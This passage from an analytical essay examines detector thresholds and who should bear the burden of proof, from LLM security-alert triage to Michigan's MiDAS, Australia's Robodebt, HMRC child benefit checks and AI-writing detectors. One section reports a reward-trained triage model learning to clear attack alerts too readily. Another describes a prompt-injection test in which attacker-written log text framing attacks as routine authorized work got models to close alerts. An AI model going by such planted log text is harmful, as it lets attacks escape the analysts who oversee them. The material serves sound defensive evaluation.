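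Nobody could write that program without knowing the answers, and it would fail at a company where harmless software sends many invalid requests. But its score shows that the benchmark contains very few hard cases. A model does well if it recognizes that repeated invalid requests are probably a scan. Of the five attack alerts from other rules, AIDA missed four. Three of its seven misses were alerts whose log entries were identical to benign ones except for the time and a process number, so even a careful reader could not have told them apart from those entries alone.

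Counting missed alerts also overstates the harm the simpler methods would have done to the company. The 220 alerts came from two activities, a search for hidden directories and a scan for weaknesses in WordPress, the website software. Direct-Prompt missed 40 of the 126 alerts about directories and 47 of the 94 about WordPress, but it escalated dozens about each activity, so an analyst would have learned of both.

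A second scenario tested AIDA on more varied attacks, including password cracking and data theft. Of the 337 alerts, 20 were attacks. AIDA missed one and raised two false alarms, which suggests that its success doesn't depend entirely on the two web-server rules. But with only 20 attacks, its true miss rate could be as high as about 22%. For the missed attack, the Strategist searched for a web address that the attacker had requested only once during a long scan, so the search returned only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge received the same incomplete evidence and agreed to clear the alert. Withholding the Strategist's reasoning from them didn't help, because the mistake was in the search.

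Whether AIDA's bar for clearing was high enough depends on how much a miss costs compared with a false alarm. In the main test, AIDA cleared 1,017 alerts, seven of which were attacks. Flagging them all would have prevented seven misses and added 1,010 false alarms, which would have been cheaper if a miss costs more than about 144 times as much as a false alarm. In the running example, a miss costs 499 times as much, so the seven missed attacks would cost $70,000, while reviewing all 1,017 alerts would cost about $20,000.

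The result would change at a company where attacks are rarer. If one alert in 1,000 were harmful and AIDA's error rates stayed the same, only about one clearance in 30,000 would be wrong, and clearing would be right even with a ratio of 499. Fewer than 8% of its flags would be real attacks, compared with almost all of them in the benchmark, so analysts would mostly review false alarms.

### A direct test in a simulated company

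In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) changed the rule for clearing alerts but kept the model and the alerts the same. This is a more direct test, but it comes from a single author's simulation, which Canale also used to test a design from his earlier essay. The simulated company has 200 employees and computer systems modelled on Google's public descriptions of its own. It faces about 49 attacks a day in these experiments, far more than a real company of that size would.

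The detection software combined weak signals about the same person, machine or service into alerts, each with a risk score. In the day and a half that counted towards the results, the software raised alerts about 39 of the 73 attacks and raised 49 false alarms. A language model then judged every alert, and the system closed any that the model called benign with a stated confidence of at least 0.7. An attack was erased if the system closed every alert about it.

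Canale then applied a stricter rule to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the smaller of the two Google models in the test. The system could close an alert only if the model's confidence was at least 0.9 and the risk score was below 0.9.

| Set-up | Detected attacks erased (of 39) | False alarms remaining (of 49) |
|---|---|---|
| No language model | 0 | 49 |
| Flash-Lite | 17 | 4 |
| Flash-Lite with the stricter rule | 11 | 11 |
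| Gemini 4 | 12 | 5 |

The models removed about 90% of the false alarms but also dismissed 31% to 44% of the attacks that the software had detected. The stricter rule for clearing alerts recovered six of the 17 attacks that Flash-Lite had dismissed, but let through seven more false alarms. That trade-off is worthwhile if missing an attack is more than about 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm.

The stricter rule seems to have moved the threshold without improving the judgments. Of the 59 alerts in which Flash-Lite could see part of an attack, the system escalated 28 under the original rule and 42 under the stricter one. Escalated false alarms rose from 4 to 11. Both pairs of rates give a d' of about 1.3, while the criterion falls from about 0.7 to 0.1. Under the original rule, Gemini 4 escalated 38 of the attack alerts and only 5 false alarms, for a d' of about 1.6. These counts are all small,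 but they suggest that the better model did improve the judgments.

Even with the stricter rule, a company with enough analysts would have been better off without Flash-Lite. It removed 38 false alarms but also 11 real attacks, which is worthwhile only if missing an attack is less than about 3.5 times as bad as a false alarm. A company with too few analysts could have used a simpler filter. Raising the cut-off on the detection software's own risk score until there were no more than ten false alarms a day would have caught 30 of the 73 attacks. Flash-Lite with the stricter rule caught 28, with about seven false alarms a day. The comparison somewhat favours the cut-off, because Canale chose it knowing which alerts were attacks.

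Letting Flash-Lite look up further events for itself had a similar effect to the stricter rule. It wrongly cleared only about five attacks but left 28 false alarms uncleared. More evidence in the third sense, the amount of searching, mainly made the model more likely to flag here.

### Limiting what a model may close

Canale's recommended system sends some alerts straight to analysts, bypassing the model. These are rare and severe signals, such as a program breaking out of the container meant to isolate it, and all alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more. The model judges the rest and can close an alert only if its confidence is at least 0.9. The system also has a better detection stage, which links related accounts, machines and services so that evidence about one counts towards the others.

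Canale ran this system on three simulated two-day periods with 209 attacks. The detection stage found 127, and 102 of those reached analysts regardless of the model's verdicts. Only the other 25 depended on Gemini 4, and all of them reached analysts too. The model also cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. It closed 109 alerts that showed signs of an attack, but each of those attacks had at least one other alert that stayed open. This redundancy creates work for analysts, since the system opened about four separate files for every attack it detected.

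The confidence and risk limits contributed less to this result than the better detection software. In one of the periods, Gemini 4 caught 37% of the attacks when it judged alerts from the simpler software and 67% with the better software, with 3.3 false alarms a day both times. A replay of the model's recorded answers without the limits missed four more attacks across all three periods and raised about 11 fewer false alarms, so the limits added about three false alarms for each attack they caught. Sending high-risk alerts straight to analysts, instead of overruling the model afterwards, didn't change any verdict and reduced calls to the model by 19%.

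Canale also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to do the triage, using examples that all had a confidence of 0.9. The model assigned 0.9 to every alert, so the confidence requirement never stopped it from closing one. After one pass through the training examples, it erased 15 of the 25 attacks that depended on its verdict. After two passes, it erased none but left 10.2 false alarms a day.

Further training shows how a reward can set the wrong threshold. Canale used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give answers that earn a high score. Leaving aside points for citing evidence, the model earned 1 for closing a benign alert and lost 1 for closing an attack. It earned 0.5 for sending an attack to review and nothing for sending a benign alert there. If an alert has a probability p of being an attack, the expected scores are:

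closing: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

sending to review: 0.5 × p

Closing therefore scores higher whenever p is below 40%. The threshold in the running example is 0.2%, so a model that learned this reward perfectly would clear alerts far too readily. Before this training, the model that had made one pass through the examples closed 36% of the alerts about attack types it had not trained on. In six training runs with this method, that share rose to between 43% and 86%.

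Canale treats the reward as a possible but unproven explanation. In two of the six runs, the penalty for closing an attack was five times as large, which lowers the threshold in the reward to about 15%. Compared with runs that differed only in the penalty, the share of these alerts closed fell from 57% to 43% in one case and rose from 68% to 70% in the other. This is partly because the training method compares each answer with other answers to the same alert. If those answers include only closures and reviews, a larger penalty doesn't change how strongly the method discourages a closure.

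### New conditions and adaptive attackers

After fixing the system's design, Canale generated three new two-day periods, and Gemini 4 erased four of the roughly 128 attacks that the detection stage had found. The system still caught 57% of all attacks, with 5.8 false alarms a day. The earlier result of no erased attacks was weaker evidence than it looked, because zero losses in 25 cases is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 11%.

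Attackers could also get past the stricter rule by planting false explanations. Canale had a language model write text for the parts of a log that an attacker controls, such as the name of a program or the stated reason for using emergency access. The language model received only the triage model's verdict and could try again. The successful texts described the activity as routine, authorized work. In an earlier test, direct orders to classify an alert as benign had rarely worked.

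Flash-Lite closed 19 of 46 attack cases before anyone added a false explanation. Within eight attempts, the attacker got it to close 56% of the remaining cases, or 30% under the stricter rule. The attacker succeeded less often against Gemini 4, at 17% within four attempts, or 8% under the stricter rule. Requiring high confidence offers limited protection here because a convincing false explanation can raise the model's confidence as well as change its verdict.

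The full system did better because it didn't rely on a single judgment. The attacker tried to erase seven attacks whose outcome depended on Gemini 4, and erased none of them. It twice got Gemini 4 to close the alert containing its story, but other alerts about the same attack came from logs the attacker couldn't write to. Seven attacks are too few to establish how well this protection works, and the attacker was a small model with only four attempts.

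The largest losses in Canale's simulation came before triage. He had tuned the detection rules on 16 types of attack and held out ten others. In the first three periods, the system caught 113 of 128 attacks of the familiar types (88%) but only 14 of 81 of the others (17%), and Gemini 4 caused none of these misses. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canale's detection methods found the activity of a team of test attackers only once when limited to 100 false alarms a day, though these records lacked the linked sources that the design relies on. Activity that triggers no alert is cleared by default, so a stricter rule for closing alerts never applies to it.

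## When the flagged party is a person

In the security examples, a false alarm cost a company $20 of an analyst's time, and the employee whose mail account set off the alert might never have heard about it. When a government agency flags a benefit claimant or a university flags a student, it accuses that person, who suffers most of the harm if the alarm is false. This makes the case for requiring more evidence to clear than to flag much weaker.

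When the flagged party is a person, a miss may no longer be worse than a false alarm. An agency that wrongly pays a family a month's benefit loses the same amount as a family wrongly denied it, but the loss matters far more to the family. If wrongly stopping payment is three times as bad as wrongly continuing it, the agency should stop only when the probability that the family is ineligible is above 75%.

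A flag may also lead to a penalty before anyone reviews the case, as when an agency stops payments on the day it opens an enquiry. The agency can refund the money later, but the family may already have missed a rent payment. The official who eventually reviews the case may also simply accept the flag.

Innocence is still harder to establish than guilt, and people who commit fraud can fake evidence of innocence, as attackers do. But here the accused person has to establish it, often with fewer records than a security analyst has.

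### The presumption of innocence

Criminal law reverses the asymmetry of the strict rule for clearing. The prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, the accused need not prove anything, and a jury may not treat the charge as evidence. Justinian's *Digest*, a sixth-century collection of Roman law, already put the burden of proof on the person who asserts something, not the one who denies it. In *Woolmington v DPP* (1935), Lord Sankey called the prosecution's duty to prove guilt the "golden thread" of English criminal law. Applied to a detector, this rule puts the burden of persuasion on flagging, sets a high standard for it, and makes clearing the default.

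The most familiar justification for putting the burden of proof on the accuser is that punishing an innocent person is much worse than letting a guilty one go, as in Blackstone's ratio of ten to one. The second is that the state has more power than the accused. It has investigators, can compel people to hand over records, and chooses whom to accuse, while the accused may have little money and a few weeks to reply. The third is that innocence is often hard to prove, since someone accused of doing something wrong three years ago probably has no record showing that they didn't do it.

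This third justification depends on who holds the evidence. A parent usually has better evidence of where she lives than a tax office does, so it can be reasonable to ask her for some proof. The presumption also applies to criminal charges, whereas benefit agencies and universities often decide on the balance of probabilities. Someone who applies for a benefit normally has to show that she qualifies. But accusing a claimant of fraud and fining her is much closer to prosecuting her than to checking an application.

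### Ninety honest students

Suppose 10,000 students each submit an essay, and AI wrote 1,000 of the essays, against the rules. A detector catches 80% of the AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | AI-written | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 90 | 890 |
| Cleared | 200 | 8,910 | 9,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Each flag is about 90% likely to be right, which is excellent by the standards of security software, but 90 honest students must still prove that they did not use AI. If each essay has an independent 1% chance of being falsely flagged, an honest student who submits 40 essays over a degree has about a one-in-three chance of being flagged at least once.

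The obvious evidence is a draft history, the record many word processors keep of how a document was written. Suppose 70% of honest students can produce one, and 20% of those who used AI can produce a convincing fake. A history is 3.5 times as likely to come from an honest student, but it only lowers the probability of cheating from 90% to 72%. An honest student who kept every draft would still look guilty on the balance of probabilities. For the 27 honest students whose writing program didn't save a history, the probability rises to 96%.

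The 1% average can also hide large differences between students. Suppose a tenth of the students write in a second language, and the detector wrongly flags 7% of their honest essays but only 0.33% of everyone else's. The total is still about 90 false flags, but 63 of them fall on the second-language writers. If AI use and detection rates are the same in both groups, a flag on a second-language writer is only 56% likely to be right, compared with 96% for everyone else.

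### The proof paradox

If wrongly punishing a student is ten times as bad as missing a cheat, the university should punish a student only when the probability that she cheated is at least about 91%. A flag alone puts that probability at 89.9%, which is just too low. But if 1,200 of the students had used AI instead of 1,000, the same flag would be 91.6% likely to be right, and the university could punish every flagged student without further evidence. Whether an honest student was punished after being flagged would then depend on how many other students had cheated.

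Statistics can make a person's guilt likely and still seem too little to convict on, a problem philosophers of law call the proof paradox. In 1977, L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom had paid. The organisers have no record of who paid, so they sue a spectator at random. He is 50.1% likely to have sneaked in, which is more likely than not, yet few people think he should lose. In Charles Nesson's 1979 version, 24 of the 25 prisoners in a yard kill a guard while the other hides. Each prisoner is 96% likely to be guilty, but convicting one on that figure alone seems wrong, even to people who would accept the word of an eyewitness who is right less than 96% of the time.

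Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that a court needs individualized evidence, which is evidence with a suitable causal connection to what this person did. A witness reports seeing the prisoner because he was there, but the count of 24 out of 25 is not causally connected to what any one prisoner did. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012) ask whether the evidence would have been different if the accused were innocent. They add that a prisoner who expects to be convicted on the group rate has no incentive to refrain from the crime, because he will be punished either way. Martin Smith asks whether a mistake would need explaining. If an eyewitness is wrong, there must be an explanation, such as bad light or a lie. A mistaken conviction based on the group rate needs no such explanation, because one of the 25 prisoners was innocent.

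Others think a high enough probability should settle the matter. Refusing good statistical evidence leads to more mistakes, and those mistakes also harm people. Courts also accept DNA matches, whose value as evidence comes from statistics about how rare a genetic profile is. On this view, people may be reluctant to convict the prisoner because they suspect the investigation was incomplete, which is a reason to look for more evidence.

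An AI-writing detector's flag falls between the headcount and the eyewitness. It is partly individual evidence, because it depends on the student's own text and most honest essays would not have triggered it. But a student with a very regular style might trigger it whether or not she used AI, and for her the flag fails the test that Enoch and his co-authors propose. The base rate used to turn the flag into a 90% probability also comes entirely from other people. All these positions allow the flag as a reason to investigate, but most count against punishing a student on the flag alone.

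### Averaged wages in Michigan and Australia

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to find and punish benefit fraud from October 2013 to August 2015. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* describes how it worked. MiDAS compared benefit payments with the wages that employers reported for each quarter. If an employer gave no weekly breakdown, MiDAS spread the wages evenly over all 13 weeks. A claimant who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter and then lost her job would appear to have earned $500 in each of the eight weeks she was out of work.

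MiDAS then sent the claimant a form with two questions. The first was whether she had intentionally given false information, and the second was why she believed she was entitled to benefits, with a list of possible answers. The system found intentional fraud if she chose "I needed the money", even if she had answered no to the first question, or if she did not reply within 10 or 14 days. Many forms concerned benefits that had ended years before, and the emails telling people to check their online accounts did not mention fraud. The penalty could be four times the alleged overpayment, on top of repayment. One claimant received a demand for $7,095 and a penalty of $28,380.

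The automation was partly meant to lower the threshold for finding fraud. A contractor had recommended it to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they saw the finding as too punitive.

The best-known error rate, 93%, comes from a state review of some of the 53,633 cases that MiDAS flagged as fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that a later review had covered 14,454 of 28,000 cases by May 2017 and overturned 47.5% of those reviewed. The two reviews covered different batches of cases, so neither figure is the error rate for MiDAS as a whole.

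An overturned finding does not always mean the claimant was innocent. In the later review, 72% of the reversals involved averaged wages. Reviewers reversed such a finding unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often did not. Reviewers also overturned every finding based only on a failure to reply. Once the agency had to prove fraud, it had too little evidence for thousands of its findings.

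The agency was refunding more than $20.8 million by August 2017, according to *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (State of Michigan, 2017). *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes a further $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, which a court approved in January 2024. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (FindLaw), however, a federal appeals court granted two supervisors immunity from a suit by four claimants. The court noted that these four had received notices and could have appealed before the state took any money, but it did not decide whether the forms were constitutional.

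Australia made much the same mistake on a larger scale with a scheme known as Robodebt. From 2015, the government compared welfare payments with annual income data from the tax office and spread each person's income evenly over the year. Someone who had worked for six months and claimed benefits for the other six could seem to have hidden half their earnings. To dispute the debt, people had to find payslips or bank statements that were often several years old. If they could not, or did not reply, the government could base the debt on the averaged income.

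In 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was invalid, and it later agreed to refund hundreds of thousands of people. According to the Federal Court in 2021, the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from roughly 433,000 people. These totals don't give an error rate, because the legal defect affected every debt based on averaging, including those of people who had received too much. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". In September 2025, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

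### Child benefit and unused plane tickets

In 2025, the UK's tax office, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), used airline data to look for parents who had moved abroad but were still claiming child benefit. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) gives the fullest account. If the data suggested that a claimant had left the UK and not returned, HMRC inferred that she might no longer live there. But the data recorded bookings and check-ins as well as actual journeys. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions a family who never boarded because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. Other parents had flown out and returned by ferry.

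HMRC knew that the data alone could not establish residence. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked whether each claimant was still working for a UK employer, which removed 12% of the matches. For the wider rollout, HMRC had only temporary staff available, considered the check too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process. Between August and October 2025, it suspended payments to 23,794 claimants at the same time as it wrote to ask them for evidence.

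In the letter, HMRC asked for return tickets, a letter from the child's school, bank statements and a summary from the family doctor as evidence. People who had travelled to most European countries received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. If a parent did not reply within a month, HMRC ended the payments. HMRC had expected eligible families to face only a "small additional administrational burden". In an internal document, HMRC also defended suspending payments first as a way of "prompting customers to contact us", according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*.

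A letter to Parliament from HMRC's chief executive (Marks, 2026) reported that by late July 2026, HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 claimants as eligible and found 9,300 (39%) ineligible. In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 (90%) were eligible, partly because people had flown out and come home through the Republic of Ireland. HMRC could have spared many families the trouble by checking its own records. When it reintroduced a simplified employment check, it automatically restored 5,327 payments, more than a fifth of those it had suspended.

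Even the 39% is uncertain. HMRC had found only about 1,000 claimants ineligible by the end of December, but 9,600 by the end of February. Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* reports that in January there were 5,600 open cases in which parents had not responded and HMRC deemed them to have left the country. Many of the findings of ineligibility were therefore probably based on a lack of response. That is weak evidence against someone who never saw the letter, though people who have emigrated are also less likely to answer. HMRC may also have cleared some ineligible claimants, since it later let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, which the National Audit Office thinks probably lowered the standard of evidence.

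HMRC based its decision to suspend payments immediately on a group rate, the 61% of pilot enquiries that had ended in a finding of ineligibility. In the wider rollout, the rate was 39%. At that rate, suspending everyone was justified only if wrongly stopping one family's payments was less than about 65% as bad as continuing to pay one ineligible claimant for the same period. It is hard to see why it would be that much less bad, since the same money was at stake.

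Waiting would not have cost much. At the 2026–27 rates, four more weeks of child benefit come to about £108 for one child and £180 for two. Paying all 9,300 ineligible claimants for those weeks would have cost between £1.0 million and £1.7 million, compared with the £60 million that HMRC estimates it saved. HMRC could also have tried to recover the overpayments.

HMRC has since started asking claimants for evidence before suspending payments. Claimants have at least a month to provide it, and a further month before HMRC considers ending the payments, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*. HMRC also does the employment check first again. Marks reports that almost half of the roughly 650 cases closed under the new process by late July were ineligible. About 3,400 more were still open, so that share could change considerably, but HMRC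 still finds ineligible claims when it asks first.

### AI-writing detectors at universities

Universities have had similar trouble with software that estimates whether AI wrote an essay. Turnitin, whose detector many have used, claims a false-positive rate below 1% for documents in which it finds a substantial amount of AI writing. In an independent 2023 study, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven other detectors on 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors wrongly called 61% of the essays AI-written. Newer detectors may do better, but a university cannot assume that a vendor's average applies to all its students.

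Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI, according to a 2025 report by ABC, the Australian public broadcaster. The university said these figures were overstated. It asked some students for their notes and internet search histories, and one waited months for a decision while her results were on hold. The university dismissed about a quarter of all referrals and stopped using Turnitin's detector in March 2025. That share doesn't measure the detector's error rate, because some referrals included other evidence and some honest students may have failed to clear themselves. Curtin University, also in Australia, decided to switch off the same detector from January 2026.

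Courts have looked at what supports the accusation besides the software's flag. In early 2026, a New York court held that Adelphi University had no valid basis for its finding against a student whose essay Turnitin had flagged. It set the finding aside and ordered the university to clear his record. In 2024, a federal court refused to order a Massachusetts high school to withdraw a student's punishment. Software had flagged his work too, but the document's history also showed that he had spent about 52 minutes on it, compared with seven to nine hours for most of his classmates, and the work cited books that did not exist. Such citations are hard to explain innocently, and they are evidence about that particular piece of work.

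### Reviewers who follow the machine

Agencies often reply that a person makes the final decision, but a reviewer who applies the same rule to the same data as the software will repeat its mistakes. HMRC told the National Audit Office that staff, not software, suspended each child benefit payment, but those staff had no employment check to compare with the travel data. In Michigan, the agency estimated that only about 14.8% of the fraud findings it reviewed could have been fully automatic, though the staff who made the others could use the same decision rules as the software.

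Even a reviewer with better information may defer to the machine, a tendency that psychologists call automation bias. Suppose reviewers look at the 890 flagged essays. Careful reviewers uphold 90% of the correct flags and 10% of the wrong ones, so they find against 720 students who used AI and nine who did not. Reviewers who defer to the software uphold 95% of the correct flags and 60% of the wrong ones. They catch 40 more students who used AI, but they find against 54 who did not, instead of nine.

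The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to help human overseers stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that awareness is enough, because system design and working conditions also cause the bias. They add that the bias is hard to prove in a given case, since nobody may know what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. The Michigan and HMRC cases are also ambiguous, since officials may have trusted the computer too much or may have followed procedures that left them little choice.

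A university or agency can partly measure how much a flag sways reviewers by occasionally giving them cases without saying whether the software flagged them. If reviewers uphold many more accusations when they can see the flag, and the extra ones turn out to be wrong, the review protects the accused less than it seems to.

### A bar for investigating and a bar for penalising

Fraud and cheating have victims too. HMRC estimates that error and fraud in child benefit cost £270 million a year, which the government cannot spend on other families. The Michigan agency that accused too many people before 2015 later made at least $3.9 billion in improper payments and is unlikely to recover most of the money, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan doled out $3.9 billion improper unemployment payments, audit says*. If a university ignored its detector, another 800 students could receive marks for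 work they had not done and compete with the 9,000 who had done theirs.

Targeted flags can also spare honest people from checks. HMRC's alternative was to ask all 6.9 million families that receive child benefit to reconfirm their eligibility from time to time, while the travel data led to enquiries about fewer than 0.4% of them. The National Audit Office criticised how HMRC treated the families it enquired about but urged it to keep trying new methods against fraud.

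The two concerns conflict much less if investigating and penalising have separate thresholds. Police in many countries may question someone on a suspicion far too weak for a conviction. In the essay example, suppose that missing a cheat does 10 units of harm, punishing an honest student does 100, and having a short, private conversation with an honest student does 1. If the conversation reliably exposes cheats, it is worth having when the probability of cheating is above 1/11, or about 9%. Punishment requires a probability of about 91%. The probability for a flagged student is 90%, which easily justifies the conversation but not the punishment. For students whose essays the detector cleared, it is about 2%, which is too low for either.

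The low bar is justified only if the investigation does little harm to innocent people. If the university withholds a student's results for six months, the investigation might do an honest student 50 units of harm instead of 1, and the threshold for opening it rises from 9% to 83%. Suspending a family's income also raises the threshold. An agency that wants to investigate on weak evidence should therefore keep paying the family during the investigation, check its own records first, and ask the family only for what it needs.

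If the university wants to be 99% sure before it punishes a student, its investigation also has to find new evidence that is about 11 times as likely to come from a student who used AI as from one who did not. A second detector trained on similar text might not provide that evidence, because it could misjudge the same plain style. Invented references might provide it, and so might a student's inability to explain her own argument, though nerves could explain some of that inability.

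The hardest case is a person who doesn't reply, because an agency cannot wait forever. Stopping future payments after repeated attempts to reach someone can be reasonable, provided that the person can easily restart them and receive the missed money. But an honest person who has moved house is about as likely to leave a letter unanswered as a dishonest one, so silence cannot justify a finding of intentional fraud or a penalty of four times the debt.

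## Who should have to prove what when a machine decides

If a flagged person stays silent or answers without proof, the burden of proof determines whether the agency drops its accusation or the person bears the penalty. Lawyers and economists have proposed several principles for placing that burden, and these principles often conflict when the accuser relies on a machine.

### Four principles

The oldest principle is that whoever asserts something must prove it. Without it, an accuser could freely make any number of accusations and leave other people to refute them, and software has made accusations very easy to make. Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, adds an argument from incentives. Like Kaplow, he judges rules of proof by their effect on conduct outside the courtroom. He finds that a dispute over one party's conduct has the greatest effect on that party's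 incentives if the other party bears the burden. Existing law mostly fits this pattern. An injured person has to prove that the defendant was negligent, but the defendant typically has to prove that the injured person was careless too.

The principle fails when the accuser had no way of seeing what happened. A patient who was unconscious during surgery cannot describe how the surgeon left an instrument inside them, so courts infer negligence from the accident itself and require the surgeon to answer. The principle also depends on wording, because the same dispute can be framed as a tax office's claim that a parent has emigrated or as the parent's claim that she still lives at her old address.

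A second principle places the burden on whoever wants to change the existing situation. People plan around what they already have, and changing it is disruptive. If the evidence is evenly balanced, there may be no expected gain to justify the disruption. But a machine may change the situation before anyone examines the case. When HMRC suspended child benefit before asking questions, families became the ones seeking a change, so the burden would fall on them. The principle protects people only if "existing" means the situation before the flag. It can also protect the wrong party. An intruder who is already logged in should not be able to stay merely because nobody can prove that he is an intruder.

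According to a third principle, the burden should fall on the party who can produce the evidence more cheaply. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, by Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier, turns this into a formula. Let p be the probability that the accused did what the accuser claims, given what the court already knows. The accuser should bear the burden if

p × accuser's cost of proof < (1 − p) × accused's cost of disproof

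In their model, both parties know what the evidence shows, and whoever bears the burden of proof presents it only if it is favourable. An accuser with the burden therefore pays to present evidence only when the claim is true, while an accused person with the burden pays only when it is false. The better rule places the burden on the party with the lower expected cost of presenting evidence.

Hay and Spier give an example in which 10% of people break the relevant rule and proof costs the accuser 50% more than it costs the accused. The accuser should still bear the burden unless the court's initial information is more than six times as likely to arise when someone has broken the rule than when no one has. A flag from the detector that sorted 1,000 alerts had a likelihood ratio of 18, so by their formula it would move the burden to the person flagged.

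The law already has many rules of this kind. A debtor who says he has paid must produce evidence of payment, because keeping a receipt is easy. American taxpayers usually bear the burden in disputes over unpaid income tax, because they know more about their own finances than the government does.

The formula minimises the cost of presenting evidence but leaves out most errors. It assumes that the evidence always exists, always settles the question, and is always cheap enough to be worth presenting when a party needs it, so no innocent person ever loses. In Michigan and Australia, the people accused of hiding income were supposedly best placed to produce their own payslips, but many no longer had them. The formula also treats $100 spent by a government agency as equivalent to $100 spent by a family living on benefits.

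Putting the burden on the accused can also encourage weak accusations. Hay and Spier note that someone who would have to pay to prove their innocence may settle a false claim to avoid the expense, which gives accusers a reason to make false claims. An agency that can send thousands of automated demands could benefit in the same way, even if it never intends to. In a companion article, Hay extends the analysis to the decision to sue, settlement out of court and the parties' uncertainty about who is right, and considers all three critical to placing the burden well.

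The fourth principle is that whoever created the risk must prove that it did no harm. The operator of a detector chooses the system and the threshold, benefits from the results, and decides which records to keep. Bearing the burden of proof gives it a reason to keep good records. Courts have used similar reasoning about exploding soft-drink bottles, where the injured customer could not know what had gone wrong in the factory. But if a man accuses his mail provider of blocking a job offer two years ago, and the provider has deleted its old logs to protect its customers' privacy, it cannot prove that its filter didn't block the offer, even if no one ever sent it.

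### The devil's proof

Lawyers call a demand for impossible proof a *probatio diabolica*, or devil's proof. In a standard example, the owner of a patent on a manufacturing process suspects that a rival is using the process but cannot see inside the rival's factory. A court can presume that the rival used the process unless the rival shows otherwise, or it can give the owner access to the rival's records.

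A demand for evidence that someone could not reasonably have had is known as the devil's proof. Under all four principles, nobody should lose merely for failing to meet such a demand. A patient should not have to describe her own operation, a claimant should not have to produce a payslip that her employer destroyed, and a mail provider should not have to account for every message that anyone says they sent.

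When a party can't prove what is asked of it, the solution is often to change what it has to prove. A company cannot show that no one ever tampered with an account, but it may be able to show that its access log for March is complete and contains no unexplained entries. If neither side can obtain the evidence, moving the burden just gives the other side an impossible task, so the choice has to depend on which error would do more harm. When the decision is whether to penalize a person, that usually means leaving the burden on the accuser.

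### When silence counts as guilt

Hay and Spier illustrate the effect of the burden with a videotape that shows whether the defendant was negligent. Both parties have seen the tape, agree that it is genuine, and expect the court to rule against the defendant if it sees no evidence. If the defendant doesn't show the tape, the court can conclude that he was negligent, since he would have shown a tape that cleared him. This conclusion holds whether the standard of proof is 1% or 99%.

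The opposite expectation would work just as well. If both parties expected silence to favour the defendant, the plaintiff would show any tape that proved negligence. With a fixed burden, everyone knows which expectation to hold. *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives* (2007) similarly finds that instructions about the burden can help coordinate courts and parties when evidence of care is imperfect and the parties may distort it.

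Two economists developed the general argument about silence by studying sellers. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and cannot lie about the number, but may be vague. If the seller labels a box "at least six", a sensible customer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. By the same reasoning, the customer takes a blank label to mean an empty box. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but cannot misreport them. The buyer assumes the worst about anything withheld, so the salesman discloses everything relevant.

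The same reasoning applies to 400 flagged benefit claimants. Suppose each has a record that shows their probability of being eligible. The probability is 90% for 100 of them, 60% for another 100, 30% for another 100, and zero for the rest. Claimants can show their records for free but can't fake them, and each wants the agency's estimate of their probability to be as high as possible.

If nobody showed a record, the agency would put each claimant's chance of being eligible at the average, 45%. Claimants whose records put their chance at 90% or 60% do better by showing them, so they do. The average for the remaining claimants then falls to 15%, so those with 30% records show theirs too. Only claimants with 0% records stay silent, and the agency can correctly treat silence as proof that a claimant is ineligible.

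Now suppose that 25 claimants in each group have lost their records. These 100 people, 45 of whom are eligible, have nothing to show. The 75 people who still have a record showing zero can stay silent too, and the agency can't tell them from the people who lost their records. A silent claimant now has a 45 in 175 chance of being eligible, or about 26%. If the agency stops payments to anyone who is probably ineligible, all 45 of the eligible people without records lose their money. The lost records also help the 75 people who withhold theirs, by raising their estimated chance of being eligible from zero to about 26%.

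The cost of gathering evidence can have a similar effect. A claimant who would lose $150 in fees and wages collecting the papers to disprove a $100 debt is better off paying it, even if she owes nothing. If the agency cannot check the records, every claimant will say that theirs shows a 90% chance of eligibility. The agency's estimate then returns to 45% for everyone, and a rule that stops payments below 50% cuts off all 180 eligible people.

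Both economists recognised these limits. Milgrom's full-disclosure result depends on free communication and on the buyer's ability to detect that something is missing. He suggests studying sellers who may not have the information, just as a claimant may not have kept her payslips.

A company that sells a detector can meet these conditions much more easily. It normally knows its test results, can publish them easily, and can let an outsider verify them. If it refuses to say how often its product flags innocent people, a buyer has good reason to suspect that the rate is high. Refusing to publish source code is less suspicious, because source code can reveal trade secrets.

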